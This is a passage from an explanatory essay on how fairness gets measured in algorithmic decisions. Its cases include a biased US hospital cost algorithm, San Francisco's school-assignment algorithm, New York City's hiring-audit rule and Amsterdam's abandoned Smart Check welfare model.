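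The conflict can also disappear when people's preferences have a simple structure. If people are only deciding how much weight to give urgency relative to survival, and everyone prefers a weight closer to their own ideal, then the median of those ideals beats every other weight in a majority vote. With six attributes to weigh at once, usually no set of weights beats all the others.

Averaging weights falls outside the theorem because it uses how strongly people care, not just how they rank the options. But designers must then assume that the strength of one person's preferences can be compared with another's, and a technical choice can determine how they are compared. Suppose one person cares only about urgency and another cares equally about urgency and survival. If each person's weights must add up to 1, the average weight on urgency is 75%. Zilberstein and colleagues describe a method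 in which the squares of the weights must add up to 1 instead. With that method, the average weight on urgency is 71% after rescaling to percentages. Both conventions describe each person's preferences equally well.

Designers can check how much such choices matter by running several rules on the same answers. If counting individuals, counting groups, averaging and voting would all give the lungs to Tara, the network can defend the decision without having to justify one way of combining answers. If half of the rules would give them to Sam, the network should say which rule it chose and why, because the choice of rule determined who got the lungs.

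## What is lost when fairness becomes a variable?

The score ranks patients only by what somebody decided to record, even when every way of combining people's answers would give the lungs to the same patient. A large weight on urgency doesn't help a patient whose urgency the formula gets wrong. Social scientists have long tested whether a number represents the idea it is supposed to. Their tests help separate problems that a better formula could fix from those that no formula could.

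### Measuring what nobody can observe

In *Measurement and Fairness*, Jacobs and Wallach (2021) treat operationalisation as a kind of measurement. It starts with a construct, an idea such as need, risk or good teaching that nobody can observe directly. A measurement model then links the construct to data. For example, a school district may assume that good teachers raise test scores, and estimate a teacher's effectiveness from the change in her pupils' scores. Jacobs and Wallach argue that many harms people attribute to algorithms come from a mismatch between the construct and the number that replaces it.

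Even measuring height involves assumptions about error:

measured height = true height + error

Careless readings of a ruler produce random errors, so the average of many readings approaches the true height. Heights taken from dating websites contain systematic errors, because men exaggerate more often than women and by more. Collecting more data reduces random error but leaves systematic error in place, so a million profiles would reproduce that exaggeration very precisely.

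Jacobs and Wallach describe one test of reliability and seven of validity:

| Test | Question | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Test–retest reliability | Does the result stay the same if the construct hasn't changed? | A respected teacher scored 6 out of 100 one year and 96 the next |
| Face validity | Do the results look plausible? | Using income to measure social status puts most chief executives above most baristas |
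| Content validity | Does the measure cover the whole construct and nothing else? | Arrest records include false arrests and miss crimes without an arrest |
| Convergent validity | Does it agree with trusted measures of the same construct? | A teacher with excellent reviews from her principal, colleagues and parents got a low score |
| Discriminant validity | Does it also pick up something it shouldn't? | Health spending reflects race through access to care |
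| Predictive validity | Does it predict related facts that the model left out? | Black and white patients with the same predicted spending were not equally healthy |
| Hypothesis validity | Does it fit what researchers expect of the construct? | People with low incomes tend to have worse health, but wealthy students are an exception |
| Consequential validity | What happens when people use it? | Schools judged by test scores teach to the test |

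Passing some of these tests proves little. Two crime-risk scores, for example, may agree closely because both count arrests as crimes. But even a simple check can prevent serious harm. Britain's Universal Credit benefit system added up a claimant's wages over a rolling one-month period. Someone paid £1,000 on 30 March and again on 29 April could appear to earn £2,000 a month and lose benefits. Its developers could have found the fault by moving the start date and checking whether the same claimant's calculated income changed.

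### Health spending as a measure of health need

US hospitals run programmes that give patients with complex illnesses extra appointments and help from nurses. Places are expensive, so hospitals use commercial software to find the patients who would benefit most. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examines one such product, which affected millions of patients. Hospitals assumed that the patients with the greatest needs would benefit most, and the software estimated need by predicting the cost of each patient's care.

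Obermeyer and colleagues examined the records of 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients at a large academic hospital. The software did not use race, and it looked fair by the standard of calibration because its cost predictions were about equally accurate for both groups. Among patients with risk scores in the top 5%, costs the following year averaged $35,541 for Black patients and $34,059 for white patients.

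The researchers found a racial disparity when they compared the algorithm's scores with patients' health. At the score that triggered automatic selection for the programme, Black patients had an average of 4.8 active chronic conditions and white patients had 3.8. Among patients with the same number of conditions, Black patients' care cost $1,801 less a year. The researchers suggest several possible reasons, including transport, work and childcare, distrust of the health system, and discrimination by doctors. Whatever the causes, the algorithm predicted spending accurately but underestimated Black patients' need for care relative to white patients'.

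The researchers then trained three new models with the same method, changing only the outcome each one predicted. The table describes the 3% of patients each model rated highest risk.

| Outcome predicted | Share of group who were Black | Group's share of all costs | Group's share of all active chronic conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 14.1% | 16.5% | 10.5% |
| Avoidable cost, from emergencies and hospital stays | 21.0% | 14.2% | 13.0% |
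| Active chronic conditions | 26.7% | 12.1% | 14.8% |

The study's best-known figures show a larger change. Black patients made up 17.7% of those the original software selected automatically and 46.5% of those selected in a simulation that removed the bias. The simulation replaced healthier white patients above the cut-off with sicker Black patients below it until the patients at the margin were equally ill. It used patients' actual health, which a model can't know in advance, so the retrained models are a better guide to what a hospital could achieve.

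The software's manufacturer repeated the analysis on about 3.7 million patients. By one measure, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than white patients with the same scores. When the manufacturer and the researchers tried predicting a combination of health and cost, the excess fell by 84%, to 7,758.

The number of chronic conditions is also an imperfect measure, because a condition enters the records only after a doctor diagnoses it. People who rarely see a doctor may look healthier than they are. The researchers therefore compared blood pressure and laboratory results as well, and found that Black patients were less healthy at any given score.

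Obermeyer and colleagues connect their findings to work by Passi and Barocas on problem formulation, the step in which designers turn a vague aim into a variable they can predict. Here, the choice of variable changed the share of Black patients in the highest-risk group by nearly a factor of two, before anyone had chosen a fairness metric. A hospital that checked calibration using cost would have approved the model, because the check relied on the same flawed variable.

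Predicting cost made some sense, however, because one aim of the programme was to save money. Avoidable cost may be the right outcome to predict if a hospital mainly wants to avoid expensive emergencies, while chronic conditions are better if it wants to treat the sickest people. The validity tests can show how well each variable serves a given purpose, but the hospital has to choose that purpose.

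### Choosing a metric means taking a side

Jacobs and Wallach call fairness "essentially contested", meaning people understand it in different and sometimes conflicting ways. On this view, ProPublica and Northpointe were testing COMPAS against different ideas of fairness. Because base rates differ, a court often can't satisfy both, so it has to decide which matters more.

Comparing individuals does not avoid the dispute, because someone still has to decide which people count as similar. Dwork and colleagues proposed using the best approximation that society agrees on, but Jacobs and Wallach object that this understates how hard it would be to reach and test such an agreement. Two job applicants with the same grades may seem similar to one employer but very different to another who knows that one applicant worked nights to pay for college.

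This is a weak argument against using metrics at all. A judge who sets bail without a formula also favors one idea of fairness, and may favor a different one the next day. The greater danger is that people won't notice that a choice was made. A court that reports only that its model "passed a fairness test" hides a moral decision from the defendants it affects. It could instead explain that innocent defendants in both groups are equally likely to be jailed by mistake, but that the same score indicates a different level of risk in each group.

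Truong, Zimmermann and Heidari (2025), in *Toward Valid Measurement Of (Un)fairness For Generative AI*, propose a way to make such choices visible. The designer must name the benefit or harm, the morally arbitrary factors that should not affect it, and the morally decisive factors that may justify a difference. Write b for the benefit, s for the arbitrary factors and d for the decisive ones. The system is fair if the distribution of benefits satisfies

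F(b | s, d) = F(b | s′, d)

for every level of d and any two groups s and s′. For a loan, if the decisive factor is whether an applicant would repay, this amounts to equal error rates. If nothing may justify a difference, it becomes demographic parity.

The proposal is for systems that produce text or images, where the benefit is harder to identify than a loan approval. If a chatbot writes reference letters, the benefit might be the strength of the letter, the arbitrary factor the employee's gender, and the decisive factor her work record. Someone still has to measure the letter's strength, and a developer might use another language model for that, which would also need testing. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (2025) applies Jacobs and Wallach's framework to language models used as judges. Truong and colleagues do not claim to settle which factors are arbitrary. People who use their formula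 have to state their disagreements openly, which is useful even if the disagreements are never resolved.

### Respect, voice and history

A welfare agency might refuse two claimants for the same reason, one through an official who listens and explains the decision and the other by form letter. Every metric described so far would count these refusals the same way. In their study of credit metrics, Luo and colleagues note that fairness in the interaction is relatively hard to measure because it depends on whether people understand the information they receive and feel respected.

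The agency could measure some of this by tracking appeals, how many letters give a specific reason, and how long claimants wait for a hearing. These figures would expose an agency that never listens to anyone. But they can't show whether a particular official took a claimant seriously, and staff may hold very short hearings to meet a target. Schools similarly manipulated teacher scores.

A measure of fairness can also leave out history. Two loan applicants may have the same savings and income, even though banks refused to lend to one applicant's family because of its race. The equal opportunity criterion treats the two alike if both would repay. Jacobs and Wallach argue that a definition of fairness that omits justice entirely would probably do little to remedy such wrongs.

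A bank could add a variable for past discrimination against an applicant's family. It would then have to choose a weight, which depends on how much the family is owed and whether this bank, other banks or the government should pay. Historical records could help establish what happened and how much the family lost, but not who should pay for it.

### A sound algorithm and the families who used it

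Every model also leaves out some of what people do before and after it runs. Selbst and colleagues warned about errors of abstraction. A model replaces people with simplified records, and the system can break down if these omit important ways people and technology interact. *Modeling Assumptions Clash with the Real World* (Robertson, Nguyen and Salehi, 2021) draws on this warning and examines how this happened in San Francisco's public schools.

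In 2011 the city adopted a version of the "top trading cycles" algorithm, which lets families rank as many schools as they like. Elementary schools give priority first to siblings of current pupils, then to children from areas with the lowest test scores. Suppose Mina has priority at Hill School but prefers Lake School, while Leo has priority at Lake but prefers Hill. The algorithm links each child to their favourite school with space, and each school to the child with the highest priority there. The links form a loop from Mina to Lake, Leo, Hill and back to Mina, so both children get their favourite school. The process then repeats for everyone else.

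A family can't gain by hiding its true preferences. A child can safely point to her favourite school first, because any school she could have obtained by trading in this round stays available to her until she gets a place. The result is also efficient, meaning no child can get a school they like better without another child getting one they like less.

The algorithm does have these properties, but it did not achieve the district's first goal, which was to reduce racial isolation in schools. In December 2018 the Board of Education found that segregation had increased since the algorithm was introduced, and voted to replace the system. Data on 4,594 kindergarten applicants in 2017 show how families could receive their first choices without gaining equal access to the strongest schools.

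| | Children with area priority | Other children |
|---|---|---|
| Received their first choice | 96% | 58% |
| Average number of schools ranked | 5.5 | 11.6 |
| Third-graders meeting the English standard at the school they joined | 45.0% | 57.2% |

If success means satisfying preferences, the system served children with area priority far better than other children. The priority also helped them get into better schools, because only 31.6% of third-graders met the standard at the average school in their neighbourhoods. But the priority could not make a distant school easier to travel to. One parent without a car recalled an official suggesting a school three blocks uphill for a kindergartner with special needs.

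The model also assumed that families knew what they wanted and trusted the procedure. One parent compared touring schools to a full-time job. None of the 13 parents interviewed felt they clearly understood the algorithm, and one said it could be "bingo in the background". Another had heard, wrongly, that listing only two schools would improve the chance of getting one of them. Following that advice could leave a child with a school the family hadn't chosen.

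The interviews included few poor families, and every household that answered the question about education had at least one parent with a degree. They therefore reveal little about the barriers poorer parents face. The evidence of confusion is more worrying as a result, because less educated parents would probably have found the system at least as hard to follow. The evidence of strategic behaviour is weaker. Robertson and colleagues suggest that longer lists may show better-off families trying to game the system, but listing twelve schools is also a sensible precaution for a family without priority. The study also can't show how much of the rise in segregation the algorithm caused.

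The district could fix some of these failures by publishing each child's chances at each school, or by asking families how much they value a short journey or a language programme. But better information would not necessarily produce mixed schools. Families' preferences were already divided by race and income, and an algorithm that satisfies those preferences efficiently will tend to reproduce the division. Robertson and colleagues cite Hitzig's argument that treating everyone's first choice as the ideal outcome is a view about justice, although economists often present it as simply optimal.

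### Why a stated number may still be better

A defender of algorithms could accept all these criticisms and still prefer a formula to an official's judgment. Obermeyer and colleagues could find the $1,801 gap because the software applied one rule to thousands of people and they could compare its scores with patients' records. Researchers can also retrain software to predict a different outcome and quickly measure the effect, which they can't do with a doctor who underestimates her Black patients' needs.

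The same hospital provides some evidence for this view. Doctors considered whether to enrol patients with scores above the 55th percentile. Of the patients who enrolled, 19.2% were Black. Choosing at random among patients with similar scores would have produced 18.3%, and the gap between the two figures could easily be due to chance. Choosing those with the worst predicted health at each score level would have produced 26.9%. The doctors' discretion therefore did little to correct the software's mistake.

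Some parents in San Francisco bypassed the algorithm. On Reddit, they advised each other to visit the enrolment office repeatedly, stay on waiting lists until ten days into the school year, or leave the public system. Families with time and money can do these things more easily, so discretion may have benefited the families who needed it least.

But people can challenge a number only if they can find out how it was produced. Obermeyer and colleagues had unusual access, and they note that companies usually keep large-scale algorithms private. People may also question a number less because it looks neutral. The documentation for COMPAS describes its method as "objective", which Jacobs and Wallach dispute because every measurement model rests on assumptions. The case for numbers is strong when an agency publishes the outcome it predicts, its reasons for choosing that outcome and the results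 for different groups. When the agency keeps these secret, a claimant may find a formula even harder to challenge than an official's decision, because she can at least question the official.

### Criteria written by affected people

Designers could also lose less in translation by letting people write their own fairness criteria. In the February 2026 study *Empowering Affected Individuals to Shape AI Fairness Assessments*, Luo, Ghanta and colleagues (2026) asked 18 people without AI training to do this for a credit model. The participants first described fairness in their own words. Then, in sessions of about 95 minutes, they turned their ideas into precise rules with the help of an interactive tool and a researcher. They produced 47 criteria:

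| Kind of criterion | Number | Example |
|---|---|---|
| One existing metric | 15 | Equal opportunity for unskilled workers and people in other jobs |
| Several existing metrics combined | 8 | Changing a person's gender never changes the prediction, and men and women get good ratings equally often |
| A new rule about outcomes | 6 | A limit on how often the model rates good borrowers as bad |
| A new rule about how the model decides | 18 | Gender, foreign-worker status and telephone registration must not be inputs |

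More than two-thirds of the criteria went beyond choosing one metric from a list. The tool could not express the ten criteria that excluded inputs from the model or the three about the model's overall error rate. The researchers coded unsupported criteria by hand during the sessions, so a computer could check these too.

This is encouraging, but the participants knew from the start that they had to produce something measurable. None of the model's 20 inputs could represent a person's wish for a chance to explain a missed payment before the bank refused her. People can turn many of their ideas about fairness into formulas, but we can't tell from the study how many other ideas they set aside.

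Turning participants' criteria into formulas also changed some of their meaning. The tool scored rules about the decision process by the percentage that the model followed. If a participant wrote five rules, a model that broke only the one against using gender would score 80%, the same as a model that broke only a minor rule about the purpose of the loan. The paper describes another criterion as covering loans of up to one year, but its formula covers 0 to 24 months. When the data contained nobody in a group that a participant wanted to protect, the software generated artificial applicants and based the result on them.

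Participants probably caught some mistakes when they reviewed the criteria that researchers had helped them write. A bank could go further by showing each participant several applicants whom her rule and the current model would treat differently, and asking whether the rule did what she intended. It would also need a model simple enough for people to see how much each input counts, or a reliable way to estimate this for a more complex one.

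### What better measurement can repair

Better measurement can correct a number that doesn't capture what its designers wanted. A hospital can measure illness instead of spending, and a benefits agency can stop counting two months' wages as one month's. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* describes a method for finding such errors from little data. The researchers used 1,024 patient records to test whether it could identify which of three outcomes would produce the least bias: total cost, avoidable cost or active chronic conditions. They report that it worked well even with small samples. But the method can only choose among outcomes that someone has thought to measure, so patients and nurses may still notice problems it misses.

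Measurement can also reveal more of what happens outside the model, such as travel times, unanswered letters and appeals that never succeed. Respect is harder to measure, because a completed hearing may still be a formality. And measurement can't settle what an institution should try to achieve, or what it owes people for past wrongs. More accurate data may even sharpen these disagreements by showing exactly who gains and who loses.

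San Francisco now faces such a choice. The school board approved a new system based on school zones in 2020, but the city's school district, SFUSD, kept citywide choice for the 2026–27 school year (SFUSD, *April 2025 Update*, 2025). In October 2026 the board backed a move towards neighbourhood-based assignment. According to SFUSD (2026), the final vote is due on 13 April 2027, and the new system would start with children who enrol in 2028–29. The district also plans to invest in schools in every neighbourhood, beginning with the most underserved.

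An assignment algorithm can't improve a school, so a discussion only of how to assign children would have left out that investment. But about 75% of the children with area priority in 2017 enrolled outside the priority areas, and neighbourhood assignment could take that option away from many such families. Researchers can estimate how each plan would affect journeys, test results and segregation, but the board will still have to decide how much integration, if any, to give up so that children can attend schools closer to home.

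## Who chooses the fairness rule today, and how much say have affected people had?

San Francisco's elected school board will vote in public on how to assign children to schools. Few fairness rules are decided this publicly. A product team, its customer or a regulator usually chooses the rule, and the people it affects may never learn that anyone made a choice.

### Product teams and their customers

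Holstein, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018), in *Improving Fairness in Machine Learning Systems*, interviewed 35 people who built machine-learning products at ten major companies, then surveyed 267 others in the industry. Most interviewees' teams had no fairness metric for tracking their progress. Only about a quarter of survey respondents were asked about this, and 23% of those said it was very or extremely accurate that their team had one. Teams often learned of unfair results from customer complaints or bad press. One engineer said a team releases its model and hears about a problem "if someone raises hell online".

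A team has to pick which groups to compare before it can measure fairness, and 62% of those asked said more help with this would be very useful. One technical director said people usually start with ethnicity and gender, but that for software that grades essays, the important divide may be between native and non-native speakers. Many teams also lacked the data to compare groups at all. To check for bias, one team working on automated hiring built a program that guessed people's sex and ethnicity from their names and internet addresses. The program was buggy, and the team decided not to use it.

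The interviewees probably cared about fairness more than most, because the researchers sought out teams whose products had made the news for bias. In the survey, by contrast, 36% of respondents said their team did not prioritise fairness at all, and 21% said it did so a lot or a great deal.

For *Assessing the Fairness of AI Systems* (2022), Madaio, Egede and colleagues ran workshops in which 33 practitioners from ten teams at three technology companies planned fairness tests of their own products. Many wanted to consult the people their products might harm, but their usual process involved only customers and users, so they relied on their own experience to decide which groups were at risk. Some considered testing on data from their company's employees, but one participant objected that such data covers only "people who type like us, talk like us".

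One of these teams made software that flags suspicious money transfers. Government auditors wanted the model to be as strict as possible, while the companies running the transfer platforms wanted a looser one that wouldn't treat nearly every client as a fraudster. Nobody invited the people whose transfers the model might wrongly flag. A team member said they "gave in to the commercial point of view", and the technical manager said that the customer defines the best metric.

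In this case the customer and innocent clients both happened to want fewer false alarms. An employer that buys software to sort job applicants has much less reason to worry about wrongly rejecting someone, because it may never find out.

A more recent study, *Practitioner Insights on Fairness Requirements in the AI Development Life Cycle* (Boufaied, Nguyen and De Souza Santos, 2025), suggests that practice still varies widely. In it, 26 practitioners described projects from many countries. Three had used explicit fairness metrics, and 11 had relied on ordinary measures of performance instead. One said a Covid-19 model was fair if its accuracy exceeded 80%. But a model that was wrong about every patient in a group making up 10% of the total, and right about everyone else, would pass that test with 90% accuracy.

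A few participants put fairness first and would extend a deadline for it. Many others ranked it below performance, deadlines or new features, and one called it "a cherry on top of the cake". Another said fairness would lose out unless somebody had written it into the product's requirements.

These studies are small, and many of the products were chatbots, speech recognition or image software, so the findings may not apply to a bank or a court. But if teams mostly measure what somebody requires of them, whoever writes the requirement has a lot of influence. Luo and colleagues note that experts often choose demographic parity partly to comply with the law. None of the borrowers in their study chose that metric.

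### What New York City makes employers calculate

Under New York City's Local Law 144, an employer may use an automated tool to screen job applicants, or staff seeking promotion, only if an independent auditor has tested it for bias within the past year. The law left the details of the test to the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP). DCWP's *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* (2023) bases it on a single number:

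impact ratio = group's selection rate / selection rate of the most selected group

This is demographic parity expressed as a ratio. The auditor must calculate it by sex, by race and ethnicity, and for combinations of the two. The combinations can reveal discrimination that separate figures for sex and race would miss, as in the lawsuits by Black women that Crenshaw analysed. The notice includes an invented example of a tool that screens résumés, from which these rows come:

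| Group | Applicants | Selected | Selection rate | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White men | 412 | 215 | 52.2% | 1.00 |
| Black women | 164 | 75 | 45.7% | 0.88 |
| Black men | 226 | 95 | 42.0% | 0.81 |
| Native American or Alaska Native women | 17 | 7 | 41.2% | 0.79 |

The last ratio depends on very few people, and would have been 0.90 if the tool had selected one more of the 17 women. The rule lets an auditor leave out the ratio for any group that makes up less than 2% of the data, as long as the published summary explains why and gives the group's numbers.

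Some tools score people without selecting anyone. For these, the auditor compares the share of each group that scores above the median, which can miss a large gap near the top. If 50 of 100 men and 50 of 100 women score above the median, the impact ratio is 1.00, even if the ten highest scorers are eight men and two women. If the employer interviews only those ten, women are a quarter as likely as men to get an interview.

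The rule sets no minimum ratio. In the notice's other example, a tool scores applicants for "culture fit", and the ratio for Asian women is 0.33. An employer that published this figure would comply with the audit rule, though it might still be sued for discrimination. The rule covers a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule other conclusions. An employer that gives the score and an interview equal weight therefore needs no audit.

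Like any form of demographic parity, the ratio does not account for whether applicants could do the job, but the alternatives are hard to calculate. To compare error rates, an auditor would need to know how rejected applicants would have performed, which employers almost never know.

The public had some say in these details. The department published two drafts, held two hearings, and changed the rule after comments from employers, law firms, developers, advocacy groups and others. Individual applicants have much less influence. Employers must give notice at least ten business days before using a tool and explain how to request another selection process, but the rule does not require them to provide one.

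Even this modest requirement has been hard to enforce. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller published an audit that called the city's enforcement "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The auditors reviewed 32 companies and found 17 possible violations, while the city had found one, according to the compliance vendor page RiskTemplate's *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026). Applicants often don't know that a tool screened them, according to the Comptroller's announcement, reposted by the local blog 100 Percent Bronx (2025). They can't complain about a tool they don't know about, so an agency that waits for complaints will miss the employers who disclose least.

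The law was still in force in August 2026, when the lawyers Cunningham and Witt (2026) described it alongside a newer one in Illinois. Since January 2026, Illinois has required employers to give notice of their use of AI and has banned its discriminatory use in employment decisions. New York City Council's *A Local Law To conduct a study and publish a report* (2026) also orders a study of how such tools affect employees.

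### Where the four-fifths rule came from

Many employers compare the impact ratio with 0.8, even though New York's rule doesn't include that figure. The threshold comes from a committee on employment testing that California convened in 1971. In *Adverse Impact and Test Validation*, the testing specialist Dan Biddle reports that a participant recalled some members wanting 70% and others 90%, with 80% as the compromise. Federal agencies adopted it in 1978 in their Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures, which New York's department cites as the model for its calculations.

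Regulators use the four-fifths rule to decide when to look more closely at a hiring procedure. Under the guidelines, they generally treat a ratio below 0.8 as evidence that the procedure harms a group, though the employer can defend it by showing that it is related to the job. A ratio above 0.8 can also count as evidence if the gap is statistically and practically significant. For example, if an employer hires 50% of 10,000 men and 45% of 10,000 women, the ratio is 0.9, but chance would almost never produce a gap that large. An engineer who builds 0.8 into software as a pass mark is therefore using a rough guide for investigators as a definition of fairness.

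The guidelines may soon be withdrawn. In April 2025 President Trump ordered federal agencies to give low priority to cases about rules that appear neutral but harm one group more than another. By October 2026 the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces federal employment discrimination law, had sent the White House a plan to withdraw decades-old hiring guidelines, apparently the Uniform Guidelines, according to Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance*. Workers could still sue over such harm, because Congress wrote that right into statute in 1991, but employers would lose the official source of the 80% figure.

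New York's rule takes its list of racial and ethnic groups from a federal form on which companies report the make-up of their workforce. The EEOC voted on 8 December 2026 to abolish the reporting requirement, according to Associated Press' *US civil rights agency drops 60-year-old requirement* (2026). Auditors can keep using the old categories, but the city may eventually have to choose its own.

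### What the EU's AI Act leaves open

The European Union's AI Act, which became law in 2024, regulates the same kind of system and classes software for hiring, credit scoring and public benefits as high-risk. Developers of such systems must examine their data for bias that could lead to discrimination and take suitable steps to detect, prevent and reduce it. The Act doesn't name a fairness metric or set a maximum gap between groups, so developers may choose demographic parity, equal error rates or something else.

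The EU AI Act's requirements for consultation are weaker still. Employers must inform workers and their representatives before using a high-risk system on those workers. Public bodies, and some private ones such as banks that score borrowers, must assess how a system could affect people's fundamental rights. According to the preamble, they could involve representatives of affected groups in this assessment, but the Act doesn't require it. Most of these duties were originally due to start in August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying those for uses such as hiring and benefits until as late as December 2027.

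Lawmakers have good reason not to write a single fairness metric into law. Hilde Weerts, a Dutch computer scientist, studied fairness methods for the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights. According to *Fairness methods alone won't fix algorithmic discrimination*, an article in the university news outlet Cursor, she concluded that these methods can measure how many more men than women an algorithm selects, but not whether the difference is justified. She also warned that there are countless ways to make two numbers equal, many of which don't address the reason for wanting them equal.

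When the law doesn't specify a fairness metric, someone still has to choose one. The institute advises organisations to assess their systems with a team that includes at least a legal expert, a data scientist and an expert in the field, but this minimum doesn't include people affected by the system's decisions.

### Amsterdam's Smart Check

Amsterdam tried to make these choices carefully for an algorithm that screened welfare applications, and it let outsiders examine the results. There was good reason for care, because the Dutch government had wrongly accused nearly 35,000 parents of childcare-benefit fraud, partly because of an algorithm's risk profiles. The scandal brought down the cabinet in 2021.

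When someone in Amsterdam applies for welfare, a caseworker decides whether to send the application to investigators, who can demand bank records, summon the applicant, or visit the home unannounced. An investigation may also delay payment. More than half of these investigations find nothing wrong, according to Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025). In 2019, the city began designing a model called Smart Check to take over the caseworker's decision. It hoped to investigate fewer people while finding more of the applications with errors. One internal document projected savings of €2.4 million a year and up to 125 people spared from debt collection.

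The model learned from about 3,400 past investigations. It used 15 inputs, such as a person's assets, earlier benefits and number of registered addresses. The designers left out gender, nationality and age, and tried to avoid proxies such as postcodes. The model flagged anyone with a risk score above 0.56.

The newsroom Lighthouse Reports obtained the code and had the city run further tests on records that privacy law prevented it from sharing. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* gives the first model's results on four metrics:

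| Question | Calculation | Dutch | Non-Dutch |
|---|---|---|---|
| How many applicants does the model flag? | (TP + FP) / everyone | 34.58% | 53.04% |
| How many flags are wrong? | FP / (TP + FP) | 39.60% | 33.33% |
| How many applicants does it wrongly flag? | FP / everyone | 13.70% | 17.68% |
| How many people who did nothing wrong does it flag? | FP / (FP + TN) | 25.86% | 43.88% |

Non-Dutch applicants fared worse on three of these metrics, but a flag on a Dutch applicant was more likely to be a mistake. Together, the figures imply that the city's investigators judged 47% of the Dutch applicants and 60% of the non-Dutch applicants in these data to deserve investigation. With base rates that far apart, no imperfect model could have equalised all the metrics. But the base rates are doubtful, because the city admitted that its labels were open to subjective interpretation. Like arrest records,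 the labels may partly reflect whom officials treated more harshly.

The city chose to equalise the share of all applicants in each group whom the model wrongly flags. Officials reasoned that a needless investigation is the harm that matters, so each group should face it at the same rate. They decided against equalising the share of flags that were wrong because they thought that figure measured the model's efficiency more than its effect on vulnerable people.

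This is a sensible reason, but because the chosen metric divides by everyone in the group, it can be equal for two groups even when their innocent applicants face different risks. Suppose the city had reduced the non-Dutch figure to exactly 13.70%, so that the model wrongly flagged 137 of every 1,000 applicants in each group. Only about 403 of the 1,000 non-Dutch applicants had done nothing wrong, compared with 530 of the Dutch. An innocent non-Dutch applicant would therefore have a 34% chance of being flagged, and an innocent Dutch applicant a 26% chance.

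### Correcting one bias and finding another

The city tested the first model on applications from April 2021 to March 2022, with no consequences for the applicants. The model was nearly twice as likely to wrongly flag people with a non-Western nationality as people with a Western one, and 14% more likely to wrongly flag men than women. The city also measured its caseworkers in the same way, which organisations rarely do. They had the opposite bias, wrongly flagging Dutch people and women more often.

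To correct the model, the data scientists reweighted its training data. In a simplified example, past investigators found errors in 40 of 100 applications from Western applicants and 60 of 100 from non-Western applicants. A common version of the method counts each of the 40 as 1.25 applications and each of the 60 as 0.83, so that both groups have a weighted total of 50 applications with errors. Among applications without errors, it gives Western applicants less weight and non-Western applicants more. A model trained on the weighted data is less likely to treat facts associated with a non-Western nationality as signs of error.

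Reweighting nearly closed the gap it targeted, so people with Western and non-Western nationalities had almost the same share of wrongful flags. Internal tests also suggested that the model was 20% more accurate than caseworkers. But the gap in how often flags were wrong grew substantially. Full-time parents, who had already been more likely than others to be wrongly flagged, fared relatively worse than before. The city had not checked for this because its bias analysis did not consider whether applicants had children.

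Lighthouse Reports goes too far in describing such trade-offs as mathematically guaranteed. The impossibility theorems don't show that narrowing one gap must always widen another, since a model that makes fewer mistakes may narrow several at once. In Amsterdam, reweighting mostly changed who bore the mistakes and did not produce a better model.

In the spring and summer of 2023, the city tried Smart Check on nearly 1,600 real applications. Bias returned in the opposite direction, as women were 22% more likely than men to be wrongly flagged, and Dutch applicants were also more likely to be wrongly flagged than non-Dutch ones. According to Lighthouse, the model also led to more investigations and was barely better than caseworkers at finding applications that deserved one.

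The extra investigations probably happened because the cut-off was too low for ordinary applicants. It suited the training data, in which more than half the cases had deserved investigation, but caseworkers had flagged only about 7% of welfare recipients. The city could have raised the cut-off. Nobody has explained the reversal of the bias as convincingly.

Chance may have contributed to the gap. The published figures don't include the number of men and women in the pilot, but if there were 800 of each and the model wrongly flagged 15% of the men, a 22% higher rate would mean it wrongly flagged 18.3% of the women. Even if the model were equally likely to wrongly flag men and women, a gap at least that large would appear in about one such pilot in twelve, which is rare enough that the gap is still a concern.

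The city gives a more favourable account on the research platform openresearch.amsterdam. It reports that the model appeared to perform better than the old method, that false positives fell, and that the bias analysis was inconclusive. The two accounts may rest on different comparisons. In both, the city could not show that Smart Check didn't discriminate, which was the condition for continuing. The project manager wanted perhaps another year of testing, but Rutger Groot Wassink, the official in charge of social affairs, stopped the project in November 2023. The city estimates that it had spent about €500,000, plus €35,000 on the consultancy Deloitte.

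The project's entry in the Dutch government's Algorithm Register gives residents a different impression. *Researchworthiness*, last changed in September 2025, lists Smart Check as out of use but still includes the claims that it treats groups more equally than the existing process on almost all sensitive characteristics and is better than staff at picking out applications.

Amsterdam then went back to using its caseworkers' judgment, whose bias against women and Dutch people it had measured but not corrected. Loek Berkers, a data scientist on the project, found this hard to accept because returning to the old process was also a decision. His objection is strong if the question is which process treats applicants more fairly. It is weaker if a model could spread a mistake to every application in the city before anyone noticed, or make the mistake harder to challenge.

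### What the Participation Council changed

Amsterdam had a Participation Council of up to 15 benefit recipients, advocates and others who advised the city on welfare. In late 2021, the Smart Check team presented its plans to the council, including the inputs and the bias analysis, and answered questions. Anke van der Vliet, a longtime member, recalls that the council wanted to know whether the system would help or harm its members. The council was still not persuaded after two more meetings.

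In March 2022 the council advised the city to stop. It argued that using age as a sign of possible fraud was discriminatory, and that the city was processing too much personal data to catch a small number of people, since only about 3% of applications were fraudulent. It also objected to the city using algorithms on residents without transparency or democratic control.

In response to the council's advice, the team removed some of the model's inputs, including age, but continued with the project. Officials chose the fairness metric, and the published accounts don't credit the council with any influence over it. The city had also consulted its data protection officer, a personal data commission and Deloitte, all of which approved.

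The elected city council had even less say during development. Its members learned about Smart Check in March 2023, a year after the Participation Council had advised against it. Elisabeth IJmker, a Green member, felt that the city was informing council members rather than asking them to vote. The council discussed the project at length only after the pilot had failed, and in April 2024 it agreed with the decision to end the project.

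Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, doubts that the Participation Council would ever have supported Smart Check, because there was "too much emotion" in the group about the benefits system. He may be right, but it would have been useful for the elected council to know that before the city spent three years on development. The members' distrust also came from experience with the system the model was supposed to improve, and they had predicted the kind of failure that ended the project.

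### What families said about child-welfare scores

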